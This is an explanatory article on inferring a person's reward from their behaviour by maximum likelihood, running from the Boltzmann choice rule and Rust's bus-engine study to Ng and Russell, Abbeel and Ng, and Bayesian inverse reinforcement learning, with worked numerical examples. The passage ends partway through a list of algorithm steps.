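# Inferring a person's reward from their behaviour by maximum likelihood

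## What the method assumes and how it works on a single choice

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a person's reward, the score they are assumed to be trying to increase, from a record of what they did. It reverses reinforcement learning, in which a programmer writes down a reward and an algorithm searches by trial and error for the behaviour that collects the most of it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell first treated the problem formally in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and identified its main difficulty, which is that many different rewards can account for the same behaviour. The maximum-likelihood version assumes that people choose somewhat randomly but take better actions more often than worse ones. It picks the reward that makes the recorded behaviour most probable.

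An observer who only wants to reproduce a person's behaviour can copy it without inferring a reward, which researchers call imitation learning or behavioural cloning. Copying gives no guidance in a situation that nobody has recorded, whereas a reward can still rank the options there. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have been high and steady for so long that past purchases give little direct evidence of what buyers would do under a lower tax. Economists instead estimated what buyers want and used that to compute their choices under the new prices.

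Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, adopted the method because people cannot write down everything they care about. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell concludes that a machine should work to further human objectives while staying uncertain about what they are. One of Russell's three principles for such machines, listed in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), is that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences. A close relative of the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is already widely used. It tunes language models on people's choices between pairs of answers and normally relies on the same rule for noisy choice, as Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias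 in RLHF by Altering Rationality*.

### A walk home as a decision process

A commuter who walks home from the station every evening can choose between two routes. The park path takes ten minutes and avoids traffic. The main road takes eight minutes, all beside traffic.

The standard description of such a situation is a Markov decision process. It consists of states (here, the corners where the commuter might be standing), actions (the streets leading off each corner), the probabilities of reaching each state after each action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A ten-minute walk is too short to need discounting, so γ can be 1.

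A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, part of a policy might be to take the park path with probability 0.8 when outside the station. A demonstration, or trajectory, is a recorded sequence of states and actions, such as one evening's walk.

The reward function could hold a separate number for every state and action, but researchers often build it from features and give each one a weight. Features are measurable quantities that the person might care about. In the commuter's case, they are minutes walked and minutes spent beside traffic, with weights θ_walk and θ_traffic, both presumably negative. Abbeel and Ng used this form in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) with driving in mind, because it is easy to list what matters to a driver but hard to specify the exact trade-offs.

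The last piece is the Q-value, written Q(s,a): the total expected future reward from taking action a in state s and then acting optimally. For the two ways home,

Q(park) = 10 θ_walk

Q(road) = 8 θ_walk + 8 θ_traffic

so the park path is ahead by 2 θ_walk − 8 θ_traffic. If a minute of walking costs 1 and a minute beside traffic costs another 0.5, the values are −10 and −12, and the park wins by 2. (It is slightly odd to suppose that a person who chooses noisily now will choose perfectly afterwards. Some versions of the method repair this, but the repair makes no difference here, since after the first turn the commuter has nothing left to decide.)

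The observer has to supply three things before any data come in. The first is a model of the environment that specifies which routes exist, how long they take, and where each action leads. The second is a family of candidate rewards, here every pair of values for θ_walk and θ_traffic. The method can only find rewards in this family. If the commuter goes through the park to look at the ducks, and no feature measures ducks, the park's appeal will show up in the estimate as a dislike of traffic.

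The remaining input is a human model, the assumed rule that turns a reward into behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call it the behavioural model and point out that creating a complete one would amount to solving many of the main questions in cognitive science. Nobody has a complete model, so in practice the observer picks a simple one.

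### The Boltzmann rule

The simplest human model, in which the person always takes the action with the highest Q-value, fails on ordinary data. Suppose the commuter takes the park path on eight evenings out of ten and the road on the other two, and the evenings are otherwise identical. A perfect chooser who preferred the park would never take the road, so the only rewards consistent with the data are those that give both routes exactly the same Q-value, and those rewards don't explain why the commuter takes the park path more often.

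Boltzmann rationality lets the person err. The probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of β times its Q-value:

P(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(s,b))

The sum in the denominator runs over every action b available in state s and makes the probabilities add up to one. The exponential form comes from older models of noisy choice in psychology and economics. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) calls the rule the most popular stochastic model in reward inference.

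The rationality parameter β sets how strongly choices follow value. With two actions, the chance of taking the better one depends on β and the gap between their Q-values as follows.

| β | Better action ahead by 1 | Better action ahead by 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 82% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 5 | 99.3% | over 99.99% |

At β = 0, the person is equally likely to choose either action, however much their rewards differ. At moderate values of β, the person is more likely to choose the better action, and large mistakes are rarer than small ones. For example, when β = 1, the commuter takes a route that is worse by 1 on about a quarter of evenings and a route that is worse by 3 on about one evening in twenty. As β grows without limit, the probability of choosing the better action approaches 1, which is how the perfect chooser behaves.

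Dividing the probability of one action by that of another cancels the denominator, and taking logarithms leaves

ln( P(a|s) / P(b|s) ) = β ( Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) )

So the odds between two actions depend only on the gap between their values. Adding 100 to both Q-values would not change how often the person chooses each action. The equation also lets us infer this gap from choice frequencies.

### Eight evenings out of ten

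The likelihood of a candidate reward is the probability of the observed behaviour under the human model, assuming that reward is the true one. It is not the probability that the reward is correct. Maximum likelihood selects the candidate with the highest likelihood.

Write x for β times the gap, that is β(Q(park) − Q(road)), and p for the resulting probability of the park path, 1/(1 + exp(−x)). If the evenings are independent of one another, the likelihood of eight parks and two roads in their recorded order is the product of ten choice probabilities:

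L(x) = p⁸ (1 − p)²

Trying a few values shows the shape. At x = 0, where the commuter is indifferent, the likelihood is about 0.00098. It rises to 0.0059 at x = 1, and by x = 2 it has come down to 0.0051; at x = 3 it is only 0.0015. To find the peak exactly, take the logarithm, 8 ln p + 2 ln(1 − p), and differentiate with respect to x. The derivative simplifies to 8 − 10p, which is zero when p = 0.8. The best-fitting reward is therefore the one that predicts the park path exactly as often as the commuter took it, and the equation for the odds gives

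x = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

The likelihood there is 0.0067, almost seven times its value under indifference. But the usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 0.79, so a rough 95% interval for x runs from just below zero to about 2.9. Because that interval includes zero, ten evenings are only weak evidence that the commuter prefers the park at all.

The estimate depends heavily on the observer's model of the environment. Suppose roadworks closed the main road on five of the ten evenings and the observer did not know. The commuter had to take the park path on those evenings, so every candidate reward gives that "choice" a probability of one, and it carries no information. The other five evenings split three to two, so the estimate should be ln 1.5, about 0.41, instead of 1.39. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat many kinds of behaviour,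 from full demonstrations to switching a robot off, as choices from a set of options. They warn that when the observer never sees the set and has to assume it, a wrong assumption can spoil the inference.

In principle, the same method applies to a longer walk with a decision at every corner, because the likelihood multiplies over corners as well as over evenings. The probability of a whole trajectory also includes the probabilities of changes in the environment, such as a crossing signal turning red. Once the observer has fixed the environment model, these are the same under every candidate reward, so they drop out of the comparison. Most of the computation goes into the Q-values, which now depend on everything that might happen later and change with every candidate θ.

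### What the estimate leaves open

The ten evenings gave a value for x, which is β multiplied by the difference in reward between the two paths. The park path is ahead by 1.39 units of reward if β is 1, by 0.69 if β is 2, and by 0.14 if β is 10. All three combinations predict the park path on 80% of evenings, so observing more evenings would not show which is correct. A commuter who follows mild preferences closely therefore looks the same as one who follows strong preferences carelessly.

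Nor does one kind of choice settle the two weights separately, since it supplies only the single equation β(2 θ_walk − 8 θ_traffic) = 1.39. Watching the commuter choose between another pair of routes, with different times, would supply a second equation and so fix the ratio of θ_walk to θ_traffic. But β would still multiply both. (What data can and cannot settle in general is a larger subject, which researchers worked out much later.)

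A common workaround is to leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1 and letting the weights absorb the scale. To measure β separately, an observer needs behaviour driven by a reward that is already known. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) gave people a reward function, asked them to act on it in a simple grid world, and found the β that best fitted their choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that β is not identifiable without such a calibration reward.

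The scale hardly matters for ranking one person's options, but it does matter once the candidate rewards have fixed sizes. Suppose an observer is weighing two candidates, one that puts the park ahead by 1 and one that puts the road ahead by 1, and the first is true. One evening the commuter takes the road by mistake. With β set at 1, that choice is about 2.7 times as probable under the false candidate as under the true one; with β at 5, it is about 148 times as probable. Ghosal and colleagues prove in general that the likelihood of the true reward after a mistaken choice shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. They advise anyone who can't estimate β well to err on the low side.

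The method has a different problem if the commuter takes the park path on all ten evenings. The likelihood is then p¹⁰, which keeps rising towards 1 as x grows, so it has no peak and the estimate is infinite. Statisticians who rank players from game results know this problem well, because they use the Bradley-Terry model, which is the Boltzmann rule for two options. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (2026) describes the infinite estimate as a faithful summary of the likelihood but seldom a satisfactory prediction. That seems right, because ten evenings in the park don't prove that the commuter would never take the road.

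A prior, which assigns a probability to each candidate reward before any behaviour is observed, limits the estimate. One convenient prior treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) shows that, for players' scores, a prior of this kind acts exactly like two fictitious games for each player, one won and one lost. For the commuter, this adds one imaginary evening in the park and one on the road. Ten out of ten becomes eleven out of twelve, and the estimate falls from infinity to ln 11, about 2.40. Eight out of ten becomes nine out of twelve, which gives ln 3, about 1.10, noticeably below the 1.39 estimated from the data alone. With so few choices the prior changes the estimate considerably, but its influence fades as more evenings are observed.

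Those adjusted figures are still single best guesses. A fully Bayesian observer keeps the whole posterior, the probability of each candidate reward after seeing the behaviour, which is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. If the only candidates were indifference and x = 1.39, and the observer initially thought indifference ten times as probable, the eight evenings out of ten would reduce the odds in favour of indifference to about 1.5 to 1. Indifference would still be more probable, even though the other candidate has the higher likelihood.

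The posterior shows how uncertain the observer should be about the reward, and maximum likelihood discards that information. But computing the posterior requires summing over every candidate reward, which Jeon and colleagues describe as often intractable. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) reports that Bayesian versions had so far worked only in fairly simple environments, such as small grids of states. For larger environments, researchers have mostly used approximations to the posterior or the single reward with the highest likelihood.

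## From models of noisy choice to the first inverse reinforcement learning, 1959 to 2004

Psychologists and economists had used the Boltzmann rule for decades before AI researchers began trying to infer rewards in 1998. By 1987, an economist had used it to estimate one man's goals by maximum likelihood from ten years of his recorded decisions. The AI researchers came to the problem independently, and at first they assumed that people choose perfectly.

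### Luce's axiom and McFadden's hidden utilities

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce, in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959), started from an assumption about how often people choose things. Luce's choice axiom implies that the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is on offer. If the commuter takes the park path four times as often as the main road, then a new third route should draw evenings from both and leave the four-to-one ratio alone. Luce proved that under this axiom every option has some positive number v, and that the probability of choosing an option is its share of the total:

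P(a) = v(a) / Σ_b v(b)

Writing v(a) as exp(βQ(a)) turns this into the Boltzmann rule.

The axiom gives wrong predictions when two options are near copies of each other, as the economist Gérard Debreu objected in 1960. Suppose the city splits the park path into two identical lanes. Under the axiom, each lane keeps the path's four-to-one advantage over the road, so the shares become 4 to 4 to 1, and the road drops from 20% of evenings to 11%. But a real commuter would presumably still take the road one evening in five, since neither route has become better or worse.

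The economist Daniel McFadden gave the same formula a different basis in 1973. In his random utility model, the person always takes the best option, but the observer sees only part of what makes it best. The total value of option a is Q(a) + ε(a), where only the person knows the shock ε(a). The commuter might take the main road one evening to buy milk at a shop there, and another evening because the park is muddy. To an observer who records only walking times and traffic, these choices seem random.

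The choice probabilities depend on the distribution of the shocks. If the shocks are normally distributed, no simple formula exists for more than two options. If they are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly the Boltzmann rule, which machine-learning researchers call softmax. Kang (2026) derives this in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* from the probability that one option's total exceeds all the others.

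A standard Gumbel draw falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)). Take β = 1, and suppose that option a's shock happens to equal x. Option a then beats option b if b's shock is less than x + Q(a) − Q(b), which has probability

exp(−exp(−x) · exp(Q(b) − Q(a)))

The chance of beating every rival is the product of these terms. Multiplying it by the probability density of x itself, which is exp(−x) exp(−exp(−x)), gives

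exp(−x) · exp(−S exp(−x)), where S = Σ_b exp(Q(b) − Q(a))

The sum S covers all the options including a, whose own term equals 1 and comes from the density. The last step is to integrate over every value that x could take. Substituting t = exp(−x) leaves the integral of exp(−St) from zero to infinity, which is 1/S. So

P(a) = 1/S = exp(Q(a)) / Σ_b exp(Q(b))

For any other value of β, every shock is divided by β, so the rationality parameter also measures how small the hidden factors are. Each shock has a standard deviation of about 1.28 units of reward at β = 1 and about 0.13 at β = 10. The two lanes cause trouble because the derivation assumes independent shocks, which would mean mud could spoil one lane of the park and not the other.

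### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

McFadden's model covered single choices. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, extended it to decisions with later consequences, using the records of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the city buses in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month Zurcher decided whether to keep each bus's engine or install a rebuilt one. Replacing an engine cost thousands of dollars, but an old one cost more to maintain and might break down with passengers on board.

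Zurcher supplied monthly odometer readings and repair diaries for 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985. Rust estimated the model on 104 of the newer ones, which gave 8,156 monthly decisions. The unknown parts of the reward were the cost of a replacement and the rate at which monthly running costs rise with mileage. Running costs included whatever value Zurcher placed on passengers' goodwill, which did not appear in any ledger.

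Engines were replaced at mileages ranging from 82,400 to 387,300, so the replacements did not follow a single fixed threshold, which would be the best policy if only mileage mattered. A perfect chooser using a threshold could not replace one engine at 20,000 miles and keep another with the same mileage, an example Shum gives in *Lecture notes*.

The usual remedy at the time was to work out the optimal policy and then add a random error to it. Rust objected that this is inconsistent, since it assumes that the person optimises and also randomly departs from the optimum. The error has to go inside the decision problem, as something Zurcher could see but the statistician couldn't. For example, a large negative shock to "keep" might be a component failure that had already brought the bus into the shop, while a negative shock to "replace" might mean that every service bay was full.

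### The soft Bellman equation

Replacing an engine this month changes every later month, so Zurcher's choice depends on expected future costs. In the ordinary theory of sequential decisions, the Bellman equation handles this by defining the value of a state as the value of the best action there, and the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. Rust's equations, in the notation used so far, are

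Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ_a exp(βQ(s,a))

The equation for Q is the ordinary one. V(s) is now the average, over all possible shocks, of the largest sum of Q-value and shock in state s, instead of just the largest Q-value. For Gumbel shocks with mean zero, this average has the logarithmic form above. The resulting Q(s,a) is the soft Q-value.

With β = 1, the commuter's two routes, worth −10 and −12, give a V at the station of ln(e⁻¹⁰ + e⁻¹²), or −9.87. This is slightly better than always taking the park, because on some evenings a hidden factor makes the road the better choice and the commuter takes it. If both routes were worth −10, V would be −9.31. As β grows and the hidden factors shrink, V approaches the largest Q-value, as in the ordinary Bellman equation.

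This removes the odd assumption that a person chooses noisily today and perfectly ever after, because the same kind of choice now recurs every month. It also makes the equations circular, because each state's value depends on the values of the states that follow it. One way to solve them is to guess V, compute Q from it, compute a new V from Q, and repeat. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so there is only one solution and any starting guess converges to it. With Rust's monthly γ of 0.9999, this would take tens of thousands of passes. Rust instead used Newton's method, which typically needed two passes.

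The equations also require each month's shocks to be independent of earlier ones once the mileage is known. Rust tested this by checking whether last month's decision helped to predict this month's. It didn't clearly help for the 1975 buses, but it did for the newer groups (p = 0.004), perhaps because some buses were persistently worse than others in ways that weren't recorded.

### Estimating what Zurcher wanted

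Rust's nested fixed point algorithm has two loops. The outer loop picks values for the replacement cost and the rate at which running costs increase. The inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for those values, which gives the probability of replacement at every mileage. The outer loop then adjusts the values to raise the likelihood of Zurcher's actual decisions. On an IBM PC, with mileage divided into 90 steps of 5,000 miles, evaluating the likelihood once on the full dataset took about four minutes.

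Rust's method was already maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning, though not under that name. He called it the "inverse" problem in a footnote, because earlier work on maintenance had started from the objective and derived the policy.

The two costs could be estimated from behaviour alone only relative to the size of the shocks, for the same reason that β and the reward trade off against each other in the commuter's case. Zurcher's accounts made it possible to convert them to dollars. Replacing an engine on the newest buses cost $9,499 on average, and the estimated replacement cost was 11.73 units, so one unit was worth about $810. The table compares two versions of the model for those buses, one in which Zurcher plans far ahead and one in which he considers only the current month.

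| | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated replacement cost, in units | 11.73 | 8.30 |
| Rise in monthly running cost per 5,000 miles, in units | 0.0048 | 0.110 |
| The same rise in dollars | $3.91 | $126 |
| Log-likelihood | −2708.4 | −2710.7 |

(Rust's text gives $3.75 for the far-sighted version, but the printed estimates work out to $3.91.) For the 1975 buses, the far-sighted estimate was only about $1.70. That difference would explain why Zurcher replaced the engines of the 1979 buses about 57,600 miles earlier than those of the 1975 buses, even though replacing a 1979 engine cost about a quarter more.

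The two columns fit the data almost equally well, but the running costs they imply differ by a factor of about thirty. Taken literally, the short-sighted version implies that a bus at 300,000 miles costs some $7,500 a month more to run than one with a fresh engine, which is hard to believe. The rejection of short-sightedness was moderate for the newest buses (p = 0.03), borderline for the 1975 ones (p = 0.05), and strong only when Rust pooled them. Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, corrected a small coding error in how the original programs grouped the mileage data and got nearly the same test results. But the data provide little information about how far ahead Zurcher looked, since changing γ from 0.9999 to 0.98 made almost no difference to the fit.

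The data also couldn't determine the shape of the cost curve at high mileage, where there were few buses. Two of the curves Rust tried fitted about equally well but went in opposite directions after 300,000 miles. Rust showed Zurcher the replacement probabilities implied by different curves and asked which looked right. Zurcher picked the ones that level off at 7 or 8% a month, which ruled out both of those curves.

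Rust then used the estimated reward to predict what Zurcher would do at engine prices that Madison had never faced. The far-sighted and short-sighted models agree at the price actually paid, because both were fitted to data from that price, but their predictions differ at higher and lower prices. The records contained few price changes, so they provided almost no data for a simple regression of replacements on prices.

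Solving the soft Bellman equation again for every proposed reward took most of the computation. In 1993, V. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid this. Choice frequencies reveal the gaps between Q-values, so the data already contain information about the expected future. As Rawat and Rust explain, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the observer can estimate the policy directly from those frequencies and use it to compute the expected future total of each feature after each action. These totals, and a correction for future shocks, need computing only once. Estimating the weights is then no harder than for single choices. However, errors in the frequencies carry over into the weights, particularly for states that the data rarely cover. Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira showed in 2002 that one can use the estimated weights to improve the policy estimate, then estimate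 the weights again, and repeat. If the process converges, it gives the same answer as maximising the likelihood of the choices directly.

### Ng and Russell's condition

A version of the inverse problem also arose in control engineering, where Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 which cost functions a given linear control rule would minimise. In AI, Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998 as a question about people and animals, whose rewards nobody can observe directly. In 2000, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* set out to characterise every reward for which a given policy is optimal.

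Let R be a list giving the reward of each state, and relabel the actions so that the person's chosen action is called a₁ in every state. Write P_a for the table of probabilities of moving between states under action a, and I for the identity matrix. The person's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

in every state. The part (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward from each state onwards if the person keeps following the policy. Multiplying by P_a₁ − P_a compares where the chosen action leads with where the alternative leads. The current state's reward doesn't appear separately because, as Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows in deriving the condition, it is the same whichever action the person takes. So the condition just requires that no alternative lead somewhere better on average.

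This condition rules out very little. An all-zero reward makes the left side zero, so it satisfies the condition for any policy. If a person with a warm room and a cold room always goes to the warm one and stays there, the condition requires only that R(warm) ≥ R(cold). Warm and cold rewards of 5 and 0 satisfy it, as do 0.001 and 0, or −3 and −100.

Ng and Russell therefore added preferences among the rewards that pass the test. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes two. The margin criterion favours rewards under which the person's action beats the next best by the widest margin, with a cap on the size of the rewards so that the margin can't grow forever. The other preference penalises the total size of the rewards, which pushes the rewards of most states towards zero, on the view that simpler explanations are better. Both fit into a linear program, which computers solve quickly.

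In the two-room example, with rewards limited to between −1 and 1, the combined criterion adds the margins in both rooms to get 2(R(warm) − R(cold)), then subtracts the penalty weight times the sum of the rewards' absolute values. The rewards that maximize it are 1 for the warm room and −1 for the cold one if the weight is below 2, and zero for both if it is above 2. In both cases the cap and the penalty determine the size of the rewards, so we learn nothing about how much the person likes warmth.

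### One mistake is enough

A more serious problem, which the commuter's two evenings on the road raised, is that real people don't follow optimal policies, and more data don't help. Suppose a person makes 101 two-way decisions, and under the true reward the better action is always worth 3 more than the other. The person chooses the better action 100 times and the worse one once. A model that assumes perfect choice assigns the whole record a probability of zero under the true reward because of the one mistake, regardless of the 100 correct decisions.

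The all-zero reward is not ruled out, because someone who tossed a coin each time would produce the record with probability 0.5¹⁰¹, which is tiny but not zero. Maximum likelihood would then choose this reward, which explains nothing, over the true one. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the slip has a probability of about 5%, and the record is about 10²⁷ times as probable under the true reward as under the all-zero reward. Ng and Russell knew of the difficulty and, as The Gradient notes, listed suboptimal behaviour as an important problem for later work.

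### Matching behaviour without finding the reward

In 2004 Abbeel and Ng avoided both problems by no longer trying to identify the reward. Their method uses feature expectations, the average discounted total of each feature along a policy's trajectories. The commuter who takes the park on 80% of evenings averages 9.6 minutes of walking and 1.6 minutes beside traffic. Any other policy with the same two averages has the same expected reward, whatever the weights are, because the expected reward is a weighted sum of those averages.

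The guarantee also holds approximately. Write μ_E for the demonstrator's feature expectations and μ for the machine's. If the distance between them is at most ε, then for any weights θ whose absolute values add up to no more than 1,

|θ·μ − θ·μ_E| ≤ ‖θ‖ ‖μ − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

So the machine does about as well as the demonstrator on a reward that nobody has identified. The algorithm searches for such a policy as follows:

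1. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

Some mixture of the policies collected by the end comes within ε of the demonstrator. To run the mixture, the machine picks one policy at random at the start and follows it throughout. Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds depends on the number of features and the discount factor but not on the number of states. They also gave a formula for a number of demonstrations that is always enough. For 64 features, 95% confidence and an average shortfall of 0.1 per step, I get roughly 100,000 from the formula, but in their experiments on a 128-by-128 grid, a few demonstrations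 were enough to come close to the demonstrator.

The same paper tested the method in a driving simulator. One author drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible, and the method reproduced each style recognisably. After 30 rounds, a person chose which of the collected policies to keep. The weights behind these policies mostly made sense, but the paper gives no guarantees about them. For the style in which the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored other cars, the selected weights slightly favoured collisions.

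The proof doesn't require the demonstrator to be optimal, so a single mistake no longer invalidates the result. But a machine that matches a person's averages also matches the average effect of their mistakes. To do better than the demonstrator on purpose, it would need to know which parts of the behaviour were mistakes.

### What the noise stands for

For Rust and McFadden, the noise consists of things the person knows and the observer doesn't. Much of the AI literature instead treats it as error: the commuter would be better off in the park every evening and sometimes fails to go there. Rawat and Rust also describe a reading in between, due to Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay (2015), in which finding out which option is best takes effort, so people sensibly settle for a rough idea. That model covers a single choice, and extending it to sequences would mean tracking what the person has learned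 along the way. (Machine-learning researchers later derived the soft Bellman equation by adding a reward for randomness itself, and Kang proves that no record of states and actions can distinguish that derivation from hidden shocks.)

For a single choice, hidden factors and errors give identical probabilities but have different implications for what would help the person. Suppose again that the routes are worth −10 and −12, with β = 1, so that the commuter takes the road on about 12% of evenings. If those evenings are errors, the commuter averages −10.24, and a navigation app that always sent them through the park would raise this to −10. If they reflect errands and mud, the commuter averages −9.87 with the hidden factors included, and the same app would lower this by 0.13. The estimated weights are the same in both cases, but they cover everything the commuter cares about under the error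 reading and omit whatever the observer failed to measure under the hidden-factor reading.

Over longer sequences the two readings can also predict different behaviour from the same reward. With hidden factors, a corner with two equally good streets is worth (ln 2)/β more than a corner with one, because the commuter can pick whichever suits the evening, but a commuter whose noise is pure error gains nothing from the second street. An observer who fits the soft Bellman equation to the walks of a commuter whose noise is pure error will expect a preference for corners with more choices and, finding none, will assign those corners a lower reward.

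Most real records probably contain both. Zurcher could have misjudged when he replaced an engine at 82,400 miles, or he could have heard it knocking. We can't tell which from the odometer readings, but we might from a record of engine faults or by asking him.

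## Bayesian and maximum-likelihood estimates from noisy actions, 2007 to 2012

In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applied the Boltzmann rule to Ng and Russell's problem, so that one mistaken action no longer ruled out the true reward. Their method computes a posterior over rewards. In 2011 Monica Babeş-Vroman and three colleagues published a simpler method, maximum likelihood inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for the single reward with the highest likelihood. Both methods score each recorded action separately, which causes a problem that the maximum-entropy method of 2008 avoids.

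### A probability for every reward

Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person is trying to collect as much reward as possible and follows the same policy throughout. Someone who was still exploring, or whose habits changed halfway through, would break these assumptions. If they hold, each recorded action depends only on the state the person was in, and the likelihood of a candidate reward R is a product of Boltzmann probabilities, one for each recorded pair of state sᵢ and action aᵢ:

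L(R) = Π_i [ exp(βQ(sᵢ,aᵢ)) / Σ_b exp(βQ(sᵢ,b)) ]

Here Q is the ordinary Q-value under R, so under this model the person chooses the current action noisily and all later actions optimally. The posterior is proportional to L(R) times the prior.

The denominator depends on the Q-values and therefore on R, but Ramachandran and Amir write it as a constant and drop it when they prove that their algorithm is fast. Without the denominator, adding 1 to the reward of every state would improve a reward function's score, even though it would not change any choice. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) write the formula in full, as above, in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

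The prior can encode knowledge about the environment. A Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero, suits environments where most states have no reward of their own. Ramachandran and Amir prove that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward under this prior when the person's policy is optimal and fully known, so the earlier penalty on large rewards was in effect a prior. They also used simulated adventure games in which a player collects treasure and avoids traps. In these games, states that differ in only one detail often have similar rewards. For example, a locked door stops mattering once the player has the treasure. A prior that included this similarity gave more accurate reward estimates than priors that treated every state separately.

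To act on the posterior, a machine has to choose a single policy. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the best choice, on average over the posterior, is the optimal policy for the mean reward. This is because the value of any fixed policy is a weighted sum of the rewards of the states it visits, so its average value over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward.

The mean can recommend something different from the most probable reward. Suppose the posterior gives 60% to a reward under which the commuter's park path is ahead by 1, and 40% to a reward under which the main road is ahead by 4. The most probable reward favours the park. But the mean puts the road ahead by 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1, so a navigation app should recommend the road. (The theorem assumes that the app must settle on a policy now. An app that could ask the commuter first would need the rest of the posterior to decide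 whether asking was worthwhile.)

### Walking through the space of rewards

With one unknown number, an observer can compute the posterior by trying a few hundred values. With a separate reward for each of 100 states, trying just ten values for each would mean 10¹⁰⁰ combinations. Ramachandran and Amir instead draw samples from the posterior with a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that spends more time at more probable rewards. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, works as follows:

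1. Start at a random point on a grid of possible rewards and compute the best policy there.
2. Propose a move to a neighbouring point.
3. Check whether the current policy is still optimal under the proposed reward. If it isn't, update it, which usually takes little work because a small change in the reward rarely changes many actions.
4. Move if the proposed reward is more probable than the current one. If it is less probable, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
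5. Return to step 2, and after many moves average the rewards visited.

Step 4 uses only the ratio of two posterior probabilities, so the algorithm avoids the sum over all rewards that makes an exact posterior hard to compute.

Ramachandran and Amir also proved that, under a uniform prior, the number of steps the walk needs grows roughly with the square of the number of states, but the proof requires the largest allowed reward to shrink as the number of states grows. They argue that this restriction is harmless because scaling the rewards back up afterwards doesn't change the best policy. But shrinking the rewards while keeping β fixed amounts to assuming that the person acts more and more randomly, so the guarantee applies more narrowly than it seems to.

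They tested the method on random environments with 10 to 1,000 states and two kinds of simulated demonstrator. One had stopped learning shortly before reaching the optimal policy, and the other looked only a fixed number of steps ahead. The posterior mean was closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's estimate, and the resulting policies lost less reward. The result is more encouraging because neither demonstrator followed the Boltzmann rule exactly, but the tests involved no people.

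### How people read one another's goals

People seem to make a similar inference when they watch someone else. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) showed 16 participants short animations of a dot, described as an intelligent alien, moving through a maze of 17 by 9 squares towards one of three marked goals. Each animation paused before the dot arrived, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. Baker and colleagues made 99 animations by varying the position of one goal, the dot's path, and whether the wall in the middle had a gap.

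Their model assumes that every step has a cost until the dot reaches its goal, and that the dot follows the Boltzmann rule. It computes the posterior probability of each goal. In one version the goal stays fixed, in another it can change along the way, and in a third the dot may visit another place first. Baker and colleagues compared these versions with a simple rule that uses only the latest move and picks the goal it points towards.

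The version with changing goals matched the ratings best, with β at 2 and a 25% chance of a new goal after each move. In one pair of animations, the dot went around the wall on a path that would suit either of two goals. When the wall was solid, participants rated the two goals about equally likely. When it had a gap that offered a shortcut to one goal, they rated that goal much less likely, presumably because a dot heading there would have used the gap. The latest move was the same in both animations, so a rule based only on that move's direction can't explain the difference.

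The experimenters drew the paths themselves, so the results are evidence about observers, not about whether people pursuing a goal follow the Boltzmann rule.

### Climbing to the most likely reward

Russell had sketched a maximum-likelihood algorithm in 1998, but Ng and Russell used linear programming instead two years later. Vroman (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis that extends the 2011 paper, gives the full method. The reward is a weighted sum of features, as in Abbeel and Ng's work, and the algorithm improves the weights step by step:

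1. Guess a set of weights θ.
2. Compute the Q-values under those weights, and from them the Boltzmann probability of every action.
3. Add up the logarithms of the probabilities of the recorded actions. This is the log-likelihood.
4. Compute the gradient, which gives the change in the log-likelihood for a small increase in each weight.
5. Move every weight a small distance in the direction that raises the log-likelihood, and return to step 2.

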